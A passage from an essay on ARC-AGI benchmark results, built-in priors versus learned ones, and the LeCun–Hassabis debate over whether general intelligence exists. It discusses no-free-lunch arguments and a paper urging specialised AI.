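The two ARC-AGI-3 scores for general-purpose models come from different ways of connecting a model to the games. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only its own notes from one move to the next. An adapter from the model's developer also preserves its reasoning. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard set-up, 81.2%.

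OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes letting an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, keep its reasoning and compress long histories. With these settings, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A model can therefore fail such a test because it forgets what it has tried, even if its prior suits the game.

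ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether a system can both apply known ideas and create new ones.

### Built in or learned

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top-ranked contest systems of 2026, which was built around a Chinese language model with 176 billion parameters rather than a hand-written list of core-knowledge priors. For the grid puzzles, several copies of the model write programs that transform the input, test them on the examples and revise them. For the games, each copy tries short sequences of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The system does not adjust the model's weights on the test games. It scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards. Frieder attributes these scores to many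 design and training choices together, not to any single component.

The leading general-purpose models can invent the kind of special-purpose languages that early contestants wrote by hand. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and devised its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

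These models were trained on a huge amount of human writing, much of which describes objects, goals, numbers and shapes. They may also have been trained on puzzles like the ones in the tests. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's analysis, reports that some models used ARC's colour codes correctly without being given them, and treats this as a sign that they had trained on ARC data. If so, the puzzles were less new to the models than Chollet intended.

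Some much smaller networks learn from the puzzles alone. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It scored 44% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The network is given each square's position in the grid, which is a little built-in geometry, but it has no built-in notion of an object. Vakde notes that every concept needed in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so the network could pick up many of the human priors from those. Faisal mentions a larger network, with 76 million parameters, that was also trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

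Building in the priors still has advantages. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a solver with no neural network that searches for the program that best compresses the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for core-knowledge patterns. It scored only 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, but each puzzle took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035, over 5,000 times less than the 2025 contest winner's $0.20. People can also read and check its reasoning. Combined, the two solvers scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

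Under Chollet's definition, high scores on the tests do not by themselves show high intelligence, because the formula divides by priors and experience, and a leading language model has had far more experience than a child. ARC-AGI-3 scoring accounts for the number of actions a player uses, so it captures experience gained during the game but not what the model learned before it. Chollet expected new puzzles to make earlier learning less useful, but this works only if the puzzles are unlike anything in the training data.

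### The bitter lesson

Also in 2019, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published the essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but that methods relying on search and learning overtake those programs as computers get faster. Ebtekar and colleagues quote his conclusion that building in "how we think we think" fails in the long run.

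In computer vision, one of Sutton's examples, researchers once designed by hand the features that a program should look for in an image. Networks with only a few built-in assumptions, such as that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears, did far better. Ebtekar and colleagues add that methods with even weaker built-in assumptions have largely replaced those networks since Sutton's essay appeared.

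The history of ARC has mostly followed this pattern. Systems built on hand-written puzzle languages led at first, but general models that learn and search now score far higher. The success of language models shows that designers need not write human priors down, but not that those priors are unnecessary, because a language model gets much of its prior from human text. A starting bias is also still needed, because the network trained on that text must already be biased toward some continuations over others.

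Sutton's lesson is also a generalisation from past research, made while computing power was growing quickly. A designer with one problem and a small budget may still do better with a hand-built solver such as Case and Danger's.

### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His main example was chess, which he said people play badly because they cannot hold enough lines of play in memory.

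Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problems it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general" because in theory they can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In his view, human brains and today's large AI models are both approximately Turing machines, the abstract computers that can run any program. He also found it remarkable that people could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

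LeCun answered that ability in principle is not enough. A trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but for most problems this would be hopelessly inefficient, so people do badly whenever resources are limited. He supported this by counting functions. Suppose the eye sends the brain a million signals, each 0 or 1, and a visual task is to answer yes or no. There are

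$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}\approx 2^{10^{301{,}030}}$$

possible tasks of this kind. If the brain has 10¹⁴ connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, it can be in at most 2 to the power of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ states, and so can perform at most that many of the tasks. This is a vanishingly small share.

The arithmetic is right, but by the same reasoning every possible machine would be specialised. A computer built from all the atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰ of them, could also perform only a vanishingly small share of these tasks. Nobody could pose a typical task, because specifying it would take about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ bits. The count rules out accuracy on every task, as the no-free-lunch theorems already did, but it does not show that people are bad at the problems they could meet.

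Chess is better evidence for LeCun. Its rules fit on a page, and ordinary computers now play it far better than any person. Finding a hidden parity rule is another example. The rule is short, and a computer can find it quickly if the labels contain no errors, but a person without a computer would have little chance. So human ability has gaps even among problems that are simple to describe.

### What a Turing machine can learn

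Hassabis's claim depends on what "learn" means. A universal computer can run any program it is given. If learning means being able to carry out a procedure once someone supplies it, people and computers can learn anything computable, given enough time and memory.

Learning from data is harder, because the learner has to find the right procedure itself. Putnam used an adversary to show that no computable predictor that always gives an answer can learn every computable pattern, however much time, memory and data it has. This limit also applies to a brain or an AI model that works like a computer program. A weaker version of Hassabis's claim still holds, because Legg's short program can learn any sequence that people could compute in practice, although no one could run that program for long.

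Computability in principle also does not settle how much data a learner needs. A program that starts with the uniform prior can represent every function on 19 points, but it learns nothing about the outputs it has not seen. Another program on the same computer might guess the rule after three examples. The two programs differ in their priors, and being a Turing machine does not determine a learner's prior.

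The other half of Hassabis's reply, about chess and aircraft, is more relevant. Evolution did not select people for designing aircraft, so their success at it is evidence that human priors work well beyond the problems that shaped them. Chess is weaker evidence because people invented it to suit themselves, and a game that nobody could follow would not have lasted. Physics is stronger evidence because nobody designed the laws of nature to be easy for people. But people study the parts of nature where they make progress, so these examples are a favourable sample.

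### The case for specialisation

Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues developed his position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the field should stop aiming for artificial general intelligence. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards.

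They require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they find that every popular definition fails. They consider definitions that refer to human abilities inconsistent, because human abilities are not general. They put Chollet's definition in this group, noting that he calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". They consider definitions that cover every computable task infeasible for two reasons. First, no single algorithm works best for every problem, which is how they summarise the no-free-lunch theorem. Second, a system with finite energy would have to spread it over infinitely many tasks, leaving almost nothing for each.

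The theorem does not support the conclusion Goldfeder and colleagues draw. It rules out a system that predicts well on every logically possible problem. AISafety.info similarly replies to people who think the theorems rule out general intelligence that the theorems hold only over the entire set of theoretically possible sequences. Averaged over that set, a specialist does no better than a generalist, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer specialists. It does show that a learner needs some assumption about its problems, as Goldfeder and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper, but the assumption can be very broad.

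The definitions they reject as infeasible include Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, which gives simpler environments more weight. Agents do not all get the same score on such a weighted average, and an agent can score well without doing well in every environment. The measure has other problems, such as its dependence on the reference machine, but these do not come from the no-free-lunch theorem.

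The argument from finite energy assumes that tasks get equal shares and that work on one task doesn't help with another, but neither has to be true. Shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on give every task in an infinite list some energy, although tasks far down the list get very little. By the regret bound for mixtures, a mixture can cover many possibilities with little extra data, though it can need far more computing time because it has to run every predictor in its pool. Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger argument when they point out that planning is intractable in the worst case and that an agent can avoid much of the difficulty by restricting the situations it has to handle.

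They also argue from experience. AlphaFold made dramatic progress by concentrating on one task, predicting the shapes of proteins, and training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at each. They expect that a system that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry will not match a specialist at either, unless it develops specialised parts inside. That exception makes the prediction hard to test, because they could explain a generalist's success by saying that it had specialised internally.

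ARC results since then do not favour specialised systems on accuracy. The best general-purpose model scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the best contest entry scored 91.25%, though the comparison is uneven because contest systems had to run offline on limited hardware. The hand-built solver with core-knowledge detectors does support the case for specialisation on cost.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson and think it is compatible with specialisation. They expect that designers of a protein-folding system will need to know less and less about proteins as computing power grows, but that the system will still gain from working only on proteins. On this view, a system can have few built-in assumptions about a subject and still specialise by training on nothing else.

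### Replies, and what each side means by "general"

Few replies to the paper have been published. Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, first published in Forbes, welcomes the proposal and calls AGI a hazy, overzealous goal. Getahun (2026), in a blog post, agrees that human intelligence is specific and that AGI has no good definition, but disputes the paper's case for specialisation.

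Others think ordinary usage is good enough. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes an argument that current language models already qualify, partly because "we credit individual people with general intelligence" on much weaker evidence. On this view, nobody has to master every task to count as generally intelligent. An older forum post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, treats generality as a matter of degree. It suggests that people using computers or working together in organisations are more general than individuals alone, though they have blind spots too. For example, people who are weak at chess can, in a sense, make up for it by writing a chess program.

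Much of the dispute is about what "general" means. When LeCun denies that people are general, he means that they can perform only a tiny share of all possible tasks efficiently. His standard is close to accuracy everywhere, which no finite system achieves. Hassabis calls a system general if it could learn anything computable with unlimited resources. Applied to learning from data, this is close to universal reliability, which no computable predictor has. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. People meet this standard, so it is achievable, but it is not universal in any of the three senses.

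The replacement proposed by Goldfeder and colleagues is also the closest to Chollet's. They define superhuman adaptable intelligence as the ability to learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns. Unlike Chollet, they don't want human performance to be the benchmark. But speed alone does not separate learning from prior knowledge. A system that already contained the solution to a task would appear to learn it instantly, whereas under Chollet's formula, that solution would count as a prior.

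They consider only useful tasks, to exclude an infinite number of pointless ones, and leave the definition of "useful" to others. The definition chosen affects which prior is best. A system judged on folding proteins needs different assumptions from one judged on grid puzzles, and a system that must be ready for any task that might become useful needs assumptions broad enough to cover tasks nobody has thought of yet.
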